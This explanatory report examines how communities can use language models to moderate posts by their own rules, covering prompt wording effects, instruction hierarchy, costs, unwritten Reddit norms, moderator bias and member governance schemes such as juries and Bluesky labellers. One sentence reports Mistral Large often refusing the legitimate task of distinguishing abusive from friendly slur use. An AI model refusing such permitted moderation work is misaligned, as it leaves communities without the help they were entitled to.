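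The supporters' group would read the same test differently, because under its one-sided policy the two verdicts in each pair should differ.

### The same rules in different words

Rewriting a policy can change the decisions it produces, even when its meaning stays the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) worked with moderators from a music platform who had labelled 2,115 playlist requests. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm or no violation, using six versions of the same policy. One was the original, and the others changed the punctuation, added bullet points and sections, shortened the text, lengthened it, or simplified it for human annotators.

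The version with bullet points and sections produced the most accurate answers, and the long-winded version produced the least accurate. Palla (2025), in conference slides with the same title, reported accuracy of 75 to 81 percent, so writing style alone changed accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Putting the policy into formats such as JSON or XML also changed accuracy.

The version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90 percent accuracy and the concise one 78.97 percent, a difference well within chance, but they gave different answers to some of the same requests. Two versions that each get 79 of 100 texts right could agree on all 100, or disagree on 42 if their mistakes never overlapped. Moderators who only tidied the punctuation could therefore change what happens to individual members' posts without noticeably changing their accuracy figures.

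Palla and colleagues began with a one-sentence definition of each category and added prohibited acts and examples in stages. Overall accuracy rose as they added detail, though unevenly across categories. Larger models were less sensitive to wording, but it still affected them. In one comparison, two versions had almost the same average accuracy, but their accuracy on hate differed by about five points. *The Gray Area* (2026), which gave models the rules of Reddit communities in eleven different prompts, also found that larger models were less sensitive.

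GPT-4o mini is an old model, and playlist requests are short and seldom political, so these exact figures won't carry over to a debate forum, though the risk probably will. Before the forum adopts a new wording, it should run both versions on the same few hundred posts and read every post whose verdict changes. It should also run the old version twice, because some verdicts may change by chance. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a history of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, which would help moderators work out later why a post was removed.

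### Whose instructions come first

Neumann and colleagues object that a community that writes a prompt controls less than it thinks, because the developer's instructions outrank the community's policy. They argue that even when the two don't conflict, language models don't follow instructions reliably enough for a prompt to guarantee anything about how a community is governed.

The ranking matters most when a community uses a model through a vendor's service. The vendor can change the model or its instructions, and the community can't inspect either. The model may also refuse the task, as Mistral Large often did when asked to tell abusive uses of slurs from friendly ones.

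Open weights remove much of this problem. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, but a community that runs its own copy of the model also writes the system message. It can keep the same version for as long as it likes. ROOST points out that nobody can withdraw the release the way Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective.

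OpenAI's experts decided which judgements to reward during training, and no prompt written by a community can completely undo their influence on the model. Retraining can change the model further than a prompt can. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Meta's researchers found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, needed 10 to 100 times less data than ordinary training on labelled examples. If that held for a community's rules, hundreds or a few thousand past decisions might be enough where ordinary training would need tens of thousands. However, Meta has its own specialists and computers, and a volunteer forum would need help to repeat those results.

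The objection about guarantees still applies to models with open weights. A model that the forum owns can misread an exception or react to a change in punctuation, and people can word posts to mislead it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that such models should only assist human decisions, and that members should be able to contest the result. That is sensible for bans and disputed political posts, but it seems too strict for every decision, since vendors' endpoints and trained classifiers offer no guarantees either and are harder for a community to correct. Neumann and colleagues also worry about what happens to moderators' knowledge when they stop applying the rules themselves, an effect that no accuracy test would measure.

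### Cost, speed and language

A small community can afford policy-as-prompt. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 each time they had a commercial model judge all 4,000 of their posts, many of which included images. That is 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post, so a forum with 1,000 similar posts a day would pay $4 to $16 for them. Longer policies cost more because the model processes the whole text again for every post. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words, and Meta's has about 26,000.

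Supplying past decisions as examples instead of rules gave about the same accuracy for the best models but was much slower. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, processed 49 posts a minute with the full written policy and about 10 with examples.

At 49 posts a minute, one copy of Gemma 4 could judge about 70,000 posts a day. Matching Perspective's peak traffic would take about 7,000 copies, although text without images would go faster. A community can run gpt-oss-safeguard on much less hardware. OpenAI says the larger version fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and TechInformed reports that the smaller one needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both versions take time to reason before they answer, but the site can set them to reason less. Shieldstral is faster because it answers with a single word.

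The smallest and fastest models may perform poorly when given a full set of rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave two of them the rules of Reddit communities and asked which rule, if any, a comment broke. A program that always answered "no rules broken" would have scored 50 percent. Given all the rules, the better model scored between 48 and 54 percent, depending on the setup, and the other stayed below 40 percent.

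OpenAI reduces the computing needed by running a small, fast classifier first and sending only the posts it picks out to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing in some recent launches. A large site could copy this arrangement, but the first classifier would apply its own standard, and the second model would never receive the posts it missed. If the first classifier picked out 60 percent of insults to voters and the second model recognised 90 percent of those, the site would catch only 54 percent. Even a perfect second model could not raise that above 60 percent. The first classifier could also pick out insults to one party more often than insults to the other.

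Communities that don't write in English have less evidence about how well these models work. Neumann and colleagues cite weaker performance in other languages as one reason few sites have adopted the models independently. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 84 percent in French, 73 in Swahili and 60 in Yoruba, and the smaller one scored 81, 64 and 53. OpenAI notes that the exam doesn't measure moderation, but a model that struggles with exam questions in Yoruba will probably also miss irony and political nicknames in that language. A Yoruba-speaking forum should therefore test the model on its own members' posts before letting it remove anything.

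## The gap between written rules and what a community removes

A model can apply a written policy perfectly and still enforce the wrong standard, because human moderators also remove posts that no rule mentions and leave up posts that a rule forbids. The best evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run over a million communities, called subreddits, and write the rules for each. Researchers have compared those rules with records of what the moderators removed.

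### Norms of a whole site and norms of one community

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. They trained one classifier on each subreddit's removals, then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate which other subreddits would have removed it too. Three annotators read samples of the comments on which classifiers agreed and worked out which norm each sample broke. They found norms at three levels:

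| Level | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (nearly all the subreddits) | 8 | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, criticism of moderators |
| Meso (a group of subreddits) | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| Micro (a single subreddit) | 15 | References to history on r/AskReddit, school-level science on r/askscience |

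According to the paper, most of these norms do not appear in the subreddits' written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for example, removed references to history and comments that cited Wikipedia, although no rule forbade either. About half of all subreddits had no explicit rules for a model to read, according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, who cite a 2018 survey by Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*.

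Nearly all the subreddits removed heated comments about Donald Trump, but whether they removed the comments for or against him depended on the subreddit. Racist abuse was unacceptable in almost all of them, while hostility towards Muslims and immigrants emerged as a norm violation in only one group of three subreddits, which share videos and pictures. Any single standard for such comments would therefore be wrong for some of these communities.

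The researchers inferred these norms from classifiers and did not ask the moderators to confirm them. The classifiers had an average F1 score of only 71.4 percent, and the annotators could not identify a norm in 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Some of the odder findings, such as a norm against "excessive hedging" shared by a group of 43 subreddits, may come from the classifiers' mistakes.

One small check suggests that the gap between written rules and removals may be narrow. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) examined 48 removals, 26 by people and 22 by bots, and found that every removed post had broken either a Reddit policy or a subreddit rule. But a rule such as "be civil" can justify many removals after the fact, and the check didn't cover posts that broke a rule and stayed up.

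### Rules that communities copy and rewrite

Written rules can also differ from local practice because moderators took them from elsewhere. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied 10,183 archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, dating from January 2011 to July 2023. They used a language model to sort each rule into one of 12 categories, then grouped the subreddits' rulebooks into seven types, from minimal to strict. The model matched the majority label of three human coders only 67 percent of the time, so the figures for particular kinds of rule are approximate.

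Between 2011 and 2013, 37 to 51 percent of each year's new subreddits started with hardly any rules. From 2016, new subreddits increasingly started with a ready-made set. Growth was the most consistent reason for adding rules, since larger subreddits were more likely to adopt every type studied. Rules against off-topic posts also spread between subreddits that shared moderators or covered similar subjects. Rules against harassment did not spread through shared moderators, possibly because each community has to adapt them.

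A rule that a community copied from elsewhere is weak evidence of what its moderators remove. If a debate forum took its ban on "low-effort posts" from a larger forum and never enforced it, a model that applied the ban literally would start removing posts that members had always accepted.

Rules about contested subjects also changed more often than basic ones. Van Koevering and colleagues divided the number of monthly changes in each category by the number of rules they observed there. The ratio was 0.88 for rules about political arguments and 0.82 for hate speech, compared with 0.70 for harassment and for off-topic posts. In 2,691 cases, a subreddit kept a rulebook but changed at least half of its mix of categories between consecutive archived pages.

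Reddit's own decisions caused some of the changes. After the site's redesign in May 2018, the odds that a subreddit would adopt a politics rule already used by another subreddit rose about eightfold. When Reddit banned a number of communities in 2020, the same odds for hate speech rules fell by nearly three-quarters, perhaps because moderators now expected Reddit to deal with hate speech itself.

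Van Koevering and colleagues found that subreddits moved to a stricter type of rulebook 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. They call the overall trend towards heavier regulation "irreversible", which seems too strong given how many moves went the other way.

### Recovering the criteria from past removals

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried to extract the unwritten criteria from the removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected. They covered 97 of the 100 subreddits, because the other three no longer exist. For each, they combined removed comments with an equal number that had stayed up. The median subreddit had about 18,000 comments for training.

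An ordinary classifier judges a whole comment without showing which words mattered. Kim and colleagues used a design that cuts each training comment at random into two pieces, a passage and whatever surrounds it. The model gives each piece its own scores, *s*, without seeing the other piece, and then combines them:

P(removed) = softmax(*s*(piece 1) + *s*(piece 2))

Softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the model until the combined probability matches what the moderators did. Because the model has learned to judge fragments, the researchers can then give it a single phrase and get the probability that moderators would remove a comment containing it. They did this for phrases of one to nine words in every subreddit. These are some of the results:

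| Phrase | r/politics | r/history | r/Games | Average of all subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "do you speak english" | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| "Russian" | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| "Trump" | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| "holy shit" | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The first two phrases scored high in r/politics because users there accused one another of being Russian spies. A model given only a civility rule might not classify "do you speak english" as an accusation.

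In r/Games, the names of some games and companies also scored high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no common rule about civility or low quality obviously covers. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored high too, apparently because this subreddit enforces its ban on off-topic posts unusually strictly. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases from questions, such as "should I use", scored high. The rules there forbid separate threads about a user's own team, but the data did not show which thread a comment came from, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the comments had broken that rule.

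Kim and colleagues also tested how well different systems predicted removals, using 100 comments from each subreddit. AUC again measures how well a system ranks comments, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| System | What it had to go on | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | The subreddit's past removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Two-piece model | The subreddit's past removals | 0.80 | 0.89 |
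| Two-piece model, reading three words at a time | The subreddit's past removals | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary classifier | Removals from 60 subreddits together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name and written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | Neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Supplying the written rules did not improve ChatGPT's average result. If half the test comments were removals, as in the training data, an F1 score of 0.68 is also barely better than a program would get by flagging everything. That program would have a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, for an F1 score of 0.67.

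Kim and colleagues give two reasons. About 70 percent of violations involve familiar problems such as abuse and spam, which ChatGPT recognises without being told, and the criteria for the rest often aren't clear from the rules. The wording of the prompts may also have played a part. Given only the community's name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, but given the rules, it had to say whether those rules prohibited it. A correct answer about the rules would therefore count as wrong whenever the moderators' decisions differed from them. The removals are also from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers seem to have collected the rules years later, so these may not be the rules that applied at the time.

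The rules did help ChatGPT in some subreddits with unusual standards, but it still did worse than the classifier trained on past removals. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, compared with 0.82 for the classifier. In r/Games, they raised it from 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the classifier.

The subreddit's name helped more than its rules did, probably because ChatGPT had learned about these large communities from its training text. A small or private forum could not count on ChatGPT already knowing about it.

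Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kolla and colleagues that found similar limits. The ChatGPT results and the GPT-3.5 test by Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric are now old, and the Bluesky test described earlier suggests that 2026 models follow a long policy better. But following written rules better does not reveal a community's unwritten norms.

### What moderators check before they decide

Moderators also use information that is in neither the rules nor the post. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 subreddits about their review queue, which collects posts that users have reported or automatic filters have held back. About half of the moderators who used the queue worked through it in order at least some of the time. Others started with users' reports or with filtered posts that might be harmless,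 or looked for several reports from the same thread, which could mean that an argument was escalating.

Over 84 percent said they at least sometimes left the queue to look for more context. They went to several places:

- The surrounding conversation, to judge tone or see who had started a quarrel.
- The user's history, to tell a single lapse from a habit.
- The log of earlier decisions, to see how the team had handled similar cases.
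- Other moderators, whom 58 percent consulted during reviews.
- Sites outside Reddit, for example to check whether a book cover was real.

A model that receives only the policy and the post doesn't see the surrounding conversation or the user's history. The site could add both to the prompt, but it would first have to decide which history counts. When a comment might have been a joke, one moderator checked the user's activity in other subreddits for signs of trolling, while another refused to punish anyone for behaviour elsewhere. For the satire group, this choice could determine whether the model classifies the parasite comment as mockery or abuse.

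Moderators also disagree with one another. About three-quarters had experienced a "collision", in which two of them handled the same report at once, though most said this was rare. Sometimes one moderator approved a post that the other removed, and the team settled it in a private chat. A record of only the final decision omits the disagreement and the reason for the outcome.

### Learning a norm from the record

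A community that wants a model to follow its practice can work from its own records in four steps.

To compare its written rules with what it removes, a community first gathers its removals and approvals. The moderators need the original text, the conversation around it, the date, the reason for the decision and whether a person or a bot made it. They should leave out removals that had nothing to do with the comment itself. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded over a million of their 4.6 million removed comments because these were replies to other removed comments, and moderators often delete replies along with the comment above them.

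The second step is to extract candidate criteria, either with phrase scores like those of Kim and colleagues or by having a language model read groups of similar removals and propose a rule for each group. The r/Games record might produce the rule "Remove complaints about a game company that add nothing to the discussion."

Moderators then review each candidate and adopt, reword or reject it. They should do this because classifiers can learn patterns that few moderators would want as rules. For example, Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", and 16 of their 60 classifiers flagged all 50. Those classifiers had apparently learned from removed complaints about moderators to flag any mention of moderators.

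The real data seemed to support the classifiers, since in 16 percent of subreddits moderators had removed more than 90 percent of the comments containing "mod". But half the comments in this dataset were removals, whereas moderators typically remove only about 5 percent of comments on Reddit. Odds of 9 to 1 in the dataset would be much lower on the site:

9 × (5 ÷ 95) = 0.47, or a probability of about 32%

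That is still high, but such removals are a small part of moderators' work. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community removed 102 posts or comments that didn't mention the moderators for every one that did.

The last step is to test the revised policy on later posts in their natural proportions. An F1 score of 0.81 on a balanced test could mean a recall of 81 percent and a false positive rate of 19 percent. Suppose moderators would remove 50 of the next 1,000 comments. At those rates, the model would flag about 41 of those 50, along with about 180 of the other 950. Moderators should read a sample of the 180 before counting them all as mistakes, because some may be violations that nobody noticed.

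### Missed posts

Moderators never see much of what people post, so a comment may stay up without anyone having approved it. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, looked for comments that broke any of eight widely shared norms in 97 popular subreddits. They estimated that moderators had removed about 1 in 20 of these comments in 2016 and 1 in 10 in 2020. Inflammatory political comments were among the least likely to be removed. Some subreddits deliberately allow comments that break these norms, so not all the comments left up were oversights.

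Posts that moderators miss can distort what a model learns even when they are a tiny share of its training data. Suppose the debate forum receives 100,000 comments, including 1,000 insults to a party's voters. Its moderators remove 5,000 comments, including only 50 of the insults. A balanced training set would contain all 5,000 removals and 5,000 of the 95,000 comments that stayed up. The second group would include about 50 missed insults. The training set would then have as many insults marked acceptable as unacceptable, and the model would learn that insulting voters is no worse than posting an average comment.

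The forum could avoid this by using only comments that a moderator had looked at and approved. But most of those would come from the review queue, so the training data would depend on what members chose to report.

### When the moderators favoured one side

*Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) establishes a link between comment removals and moderators' politics, using removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users. *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). That difference is small and doesn't itself show bias, because moderators can have political views and still apply the rules evenly. The link between each team's politics and the comments it removed is stronger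 evidence.

Huang and colleagues also found that people said less about politics in a subreddit after its moderators had removed their comments. A model trained on later records would therefore have fewer comments from their side to learn from, including acceptable ones.

In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018) measured moderation bias in a mostly liberal debate group on Ravelry, a site for knitters and other textile crafters. They analysed 350,376 posts, controlling for confrontational language and each user's recent sanctions. The odds that moderators would act against a post were 5.7 times as high if its author usually held minority views, which in this group were mostly conservative.

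Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the impact of the bias negligible, because another measure of its size, Cohen's *d*, was only 0.13. The two results are compatible because moderators sanctioned few posts from anyone. If they sanctioned 0.5 percent of posts by majority users, for example, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean they sanctioned about 2.8 percent of comparable posts by minority users, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. That difference may matter little to most members, but it would leave conservatives heavily overrepresented among the examples of rule-breaking in training data.

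The moderators may not have been prejudiced. They judged posts that members had flagged, and a liberal majority has less reason to flag liberal posts. Users who complained of bias mostly accepted that their posts had broken a rule, but objected that moderators had left up similar posts by others. Rules such as "Behave civilly" made these complaints hard to settle.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that commitment to a cause can affect which comments people remove. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* reports that participants who identified strongly with a political cause removed almost 30 percent of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16 percent of those that agreed with them. Participants who identified weakly removed about 20 percent of each.

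If the debate forum's moderators behaved like the first group, a model trained on their decisions would learn to remove comments that opposed their views at nearly twice the rate of comments that shared them. Testing the model on later posts would not reveal the problem, because the same moderators would have judged those too, and a fairer model would appear less accurate. To detect the bias, the forum would have to run a swap test or ask a politically mixed panel to judge a sample of posts without seeing the original decisions.

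The supporters' group could have the same record, with twice as many removals on one side, and think it reflects the group's norm accurately. Someone with the authority to speak for the community therefore has to say whether an imbalance is intended before anyone trains a model on the record.

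## Who decides a community's standard, and how members contest it

Moderators usually decide what a community's standard is, often because they founded the community. But a community can also let its members vote, simulate a jury of annotators, or leave each user to choose a filter. These procedures put different people in charge of the verdict on the parasite comment:

| Procedure | Who sets the standard | What a member who disagrees can do |
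|---|---|---|
| Moderators write the rules | Whoever runs the community | Persuade the moderators, or leave |
| Members vote or deliberate | The members who take part | Propose a change and win support for it |
| A simulated jury decides | Whoever allots the seats | Argue for a different jury |
| Each user picks a filter | Whoever runs the chosen filter | Switch to another filter |

### Moderators write the rules

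Typically a moderator drafts a rule, may discuss it with the other moderators, and then announces it. Practice varies, according to research reviewed in *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026). In communities with a strict hierarchy, head moderators often change rules without asking anyone, while other teams debate drafts or survey members. Members of the technology site Slashdot vote on rules, but moderators on Reddit and Twitch often think involving everyone is risky because people could manipulate the result.

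Nayak and colleagues asked 20 people who run WhatsApp groups in India to write rules for their groups with Meta AI, the assistant built into the app. Most told it little more than the group's purpose. It replied with 12 to 15 general rules, such as "Be respectful and inclusive," regardless of the group.

Some of the chatbot's suggestions were useful. Members of a support group for people with albinism, a condition that affects vision, often sent audio messages, and the chatbot suggested a rule asking that these be short and clear, which the admin had never thought of. But the drafts also missed rules that the groups already had. One admin had banned sexual material after an incident, and neither he nor the chatbot included the ban in the new rules. Another had to rewrite a blanket ban on advertising so that local residents could still promote their businesses.

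If a debate forum adopted a chatbot's suggestion of "be respectful" as a rule, it would give a moderating model little guidance. The model would have to decide for itself whether the parasite comment is disrespectful to anyone the rule should protect.

The researchers also showed the admins mock-ups of an assistant that would read a group's messages, report violations and propose new rules. Many admins said they had no right to give the assistant access without their members' consent, and some wanted to be able to withdraw access at sensitive times such as elections. Almost all opposed sharing messages about members' political views. One said she would seek the group's agreement before adopting any rule the assistant proposed. The study is small, all the admins were college-educated, and nobody used the enforcement features on real messages, so it shows what worries admins but not how common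 those worries are.

### Members vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write rules for a language model in 2023. The model was a chatbot, not a moderator, but a community could use the same procedure. As Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI*, it had these steps:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI.
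2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online tool called Polis. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two.
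5. The researchers ranked the statements by a consensus score and kept the best until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own rules contained. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.

The consensus score multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose the debate forum put its ban on insulting voters through this process. Group A makes up 65 percent of members, and 95 percent of it agrees with the ban. Group B makes up the rest and is evenly split. The ban would pass an ordinary vote with 79 percent. Its consensus score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, well below the 0.723 that a statement needed in Anthropic's experiment. With two groups, a rule needs roughly 85 percent support in each to reach that score.

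*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. The score stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but only if the software identifies the small one as a group. If a tenth of group A strongly objected to a rule, the rule's score would barely drop.

A chatbot's rulebook can omit a principle that people can't agree on, but a forum's moderators still have to decide what to do with the parasite comment after the ban fails. If the forum allows everything the rules don't forbid, members who want to insult voters get their way without persuading anybody. If it keeps existing rules until a consensus replaces them, the people who wrote those rules have the advantage. Members should therefore agree on which default applies before they vote on anything contentious.

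The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's rules and did equally well on language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the rules, and they didn't test it on moderation.

Blacksky comes closer to a moderator governed by its members. It is a community of Black users on the open network that Bluesky built, and it uses Polis to decide on new labels for harmful posts. When it planned posts that only its own members could see, it had to moderate them without Bluesky's help. A proposal to members, marisa's *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, offered three options:

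- Software would check images and videos. The team would test it on about 100,000 recent uploads, adjust its threshold after each of two trial rounds, and report every quarter how often people had reversed its labels.
- Ten to fifteen volunteers would moderate their peers. A volunteer's report would apply a label at once, and staff would recheck a random sample each week.
- A hybrid would combine the two.

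Members could appeal in any case. Blacksky says that the community reached a consensus on the hybrid. MIT Media Lab's *Who Moderates?* (2026), the announcement of a talk by one of Blacksky's engineers, says that Blacksky has since automated the enforcement of its own guidelines. Blacksky's members share a purpose, though, and consensus would be harder to reach in a forum for political opponents.

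### A simulated jury

In place of a majority vote among whichever annotators were recruited, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed choosing openly who decides. Their method works like this:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. Gordon and colleagues used the ratings that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had collected in their survey, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
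2. Whoever runs the site allots 12 seats by characteristics, for example six to liberals and six to conservatives.
3. The software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts their ratings of the comment and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the middle result. A comment with a score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The model predicts each annotator's rating from the comment's text, the annotator's groups and the annotator's past ratings, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy. A standard classifier, which gives one score for everybody, missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding only the annotators' groups cut the error to 0.81, and adding their past ratings cut it to 0.61. Most of the gain came from the past ratings, which fits the poor results of demographic personas.

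Suppose supporters of the insulted party would rate the parasite comment 1.6 on average and other people would rate it 0.6. A 12-seat jury divided equally between the two groups gives a score of 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic. With only four supporters on the jury, the score is 0.93 and the comment stays up. At least five are needed to remove it. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, which would let a member see how much a decision depended on how the seats were divided.

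The researchers asked 18 moderators, nearly all from the chat service Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. On average, these juries changed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more often on the comments whose verdict changed (about 46 percent of the time) than on the rest (37 percent).

The choice of jurors does not account for all of the 13.6 percent, because the researchers changed the model as well as the jury. The jury model predicted the average rating of the annotators who had labelled a comment more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so it would probably have reversed some decisions even with the original mix of annotators. Running it with that mix would show how many.

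We can also learn little about politics from this result. The moderators chose juries in which the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high, but the shares of liberals and conservatives did not change significantly.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could pack a jury with people of one outlook, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for. They also note that simulated jurors never discuss a case or change their minds. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people can challenge it, much as lawyers can challenge the exclusion of a juror in court.

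Some later researchers replace the recorded annotators with personas played by a language model. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulated jurors in criminal trials this way and found that their verdicts depended partly on ideology and on affinity with the defendant. Real jurors can be partisan too, but Piot and Parapar's personas were much more divided than real liberals and conservatives. The debate forum would do better to ask its own members to rate a few dozen posts each and fill the jury seats with those members.

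### Each user picks a filter

A network can also let users choose their own moderators. Bluesky, which had 41 million users at the end of 2025, allows anyone to run a service that attaches labels such as "rude" or "spam" to posts and accounts. Subscribers to the service choose whether their app hides posts with a given label, shows them behind a warning, or ignores the label. The posts remain on the network for everyone else.

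Bluesky runs its own labelling service and applies it by default to every user of its app. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the service in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They agreed with 84 percent of a sample of its labels, but in 1,000 random posts they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as it had labelled. The service took a median of about seven seconds to label pornography and 8.4 days to apply the label "rude". A label on the parasite comment, if it came at all, would probably arrive after the argument underneath had ended. The researchers annotated the posts themselves, so the first two figures measure agreement with them, not with Bluesky's users.

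Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, counted 307 active labelling services on Bluesky in April 2025. The independent ones had issued 34.5 million labels, compared with 12.3 million from Bluesky's own. Those totals don't show how many people the labels affect, because subscriptions are private. Singh and colleagues expect independent services to have limited reach, since users must find them and opt in.

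Blacksky's labelling service, still running in 2026, labels anti-Black harassment, among other things, anywhere on the network. Users of Bluesky's app have to subscribe to the service, but it is built into Blacksky's own web app. A group of one party's supporters could run a similar service that labelled insults to their party and ignored insults to its rivals.

Blocklists are a simpler tool for the same purpose. A user publishes a list of accounts, and anyone who subscribes to it stops seeing those accounts. The lists and their subscribers are public, so researchers can study them in more detail than they can study labelling services. About 2.5 percent of users subscribed to at least one blocklist in April 2025.

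### The case for local control

Letting communities set their own standards addresses the complaint that one company imposes a single standard on everybody. The supporters' group and the debate forum can treat the parasite comment differently, and neither has to persuade the whole country to accept its definition of hate.

Bluesky's blocklists provide some evidence that local standards exist and that software can learn them. Sokoto and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 858 lists to predict which accounts were on it. Over 90 percent of these models did better than a general model that predicted whether anyone had blocked an account. Half had an AUC above 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the general model. Part of that advantage comes from having an easier task, because a list of cryptocurrency accounts, for example, has a clear theme, whereas people block one another for many reasons.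 The models also judged whole accounts, not single posts.

Critics can reply that local control merely replaces a distant authority with a nearby one. 79 people created the 100 most popular blocklists, which had two-thirds of all subscribers. Subscribers automatically block any account that a list's owner adds later. Owners also make mistakes. Nearly a third of the accounts on lists had never posted anything, and some of those were on lists meant for spammers. Moderators may also be harder on a community's political minority, as the study of Ravelry's debate group found.

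Defenders answer that subscribing is voluntary and that anyone unhappy with a list or a community can leave. The freedom to leave protects readers better than writers. A subscriber can drop a bad list in seconds, but Bluesky doesn't tell writers when someone adds them to one, and they can't make its owner hear an appeal. Leaving the debate forum is also harder than replacing a spam filter, because a member who leaves loses contact with the people there.

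A second worry is that people will separate by politics. Six of the 15 blocklists with the most subscribers were political, with titles including "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", and together they had about 722,000 subscribers. Sokoto and colleagues nevertheless dispute the common belief that Bluesky mainly shuts out the right. Among active users whose politics a model could infer, 41.3 percent of left-wing users, 39.5 percent of right-wing users and 26.8 percent of neutral users were on at least one list. But in these figures, a list with one subscriber counts the same as a list with 300,000. If the most popular political lists mostly target the right, right-wing users could lose far more of their audience even though the percentages are nearly equal.

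Blocking seems to remove little contact, which is the best reply to the worry about separation. It cut only 0.82 percent of existing follower links, and blocked users posted more afterwards. Sokoto and colleagues conclude that users can shape their own surroundings without silencing others, though they also see signs of segregation and echo chambers. Both can be true because people rarely follow accounts they detest, so blocking those accounts removes few links but prevents chance encounters in replies and feeds. The supporters' group might welcome that, but the debate forum would have no debate left if each side filtered out the other, so it needs one standard that both sides accept.

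Local control also has limits that the community doesn't set. According to Bluesky's *AT Moderation Architecture*, the companies that store and transmit posts must obey the law wherever they are. Bluesky runs separate labelling services to comply with the authorities in Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, and users who connect from those countries cannot switch them off. Singh and colleagues found that these services had issued few labels, 31 in Turkey's case. Bluesky (2026) also reports that it blocked everyone in Mississippi in August 2025 because it couldn't yet meet the state's age-verification law, and readmitted adults in December.

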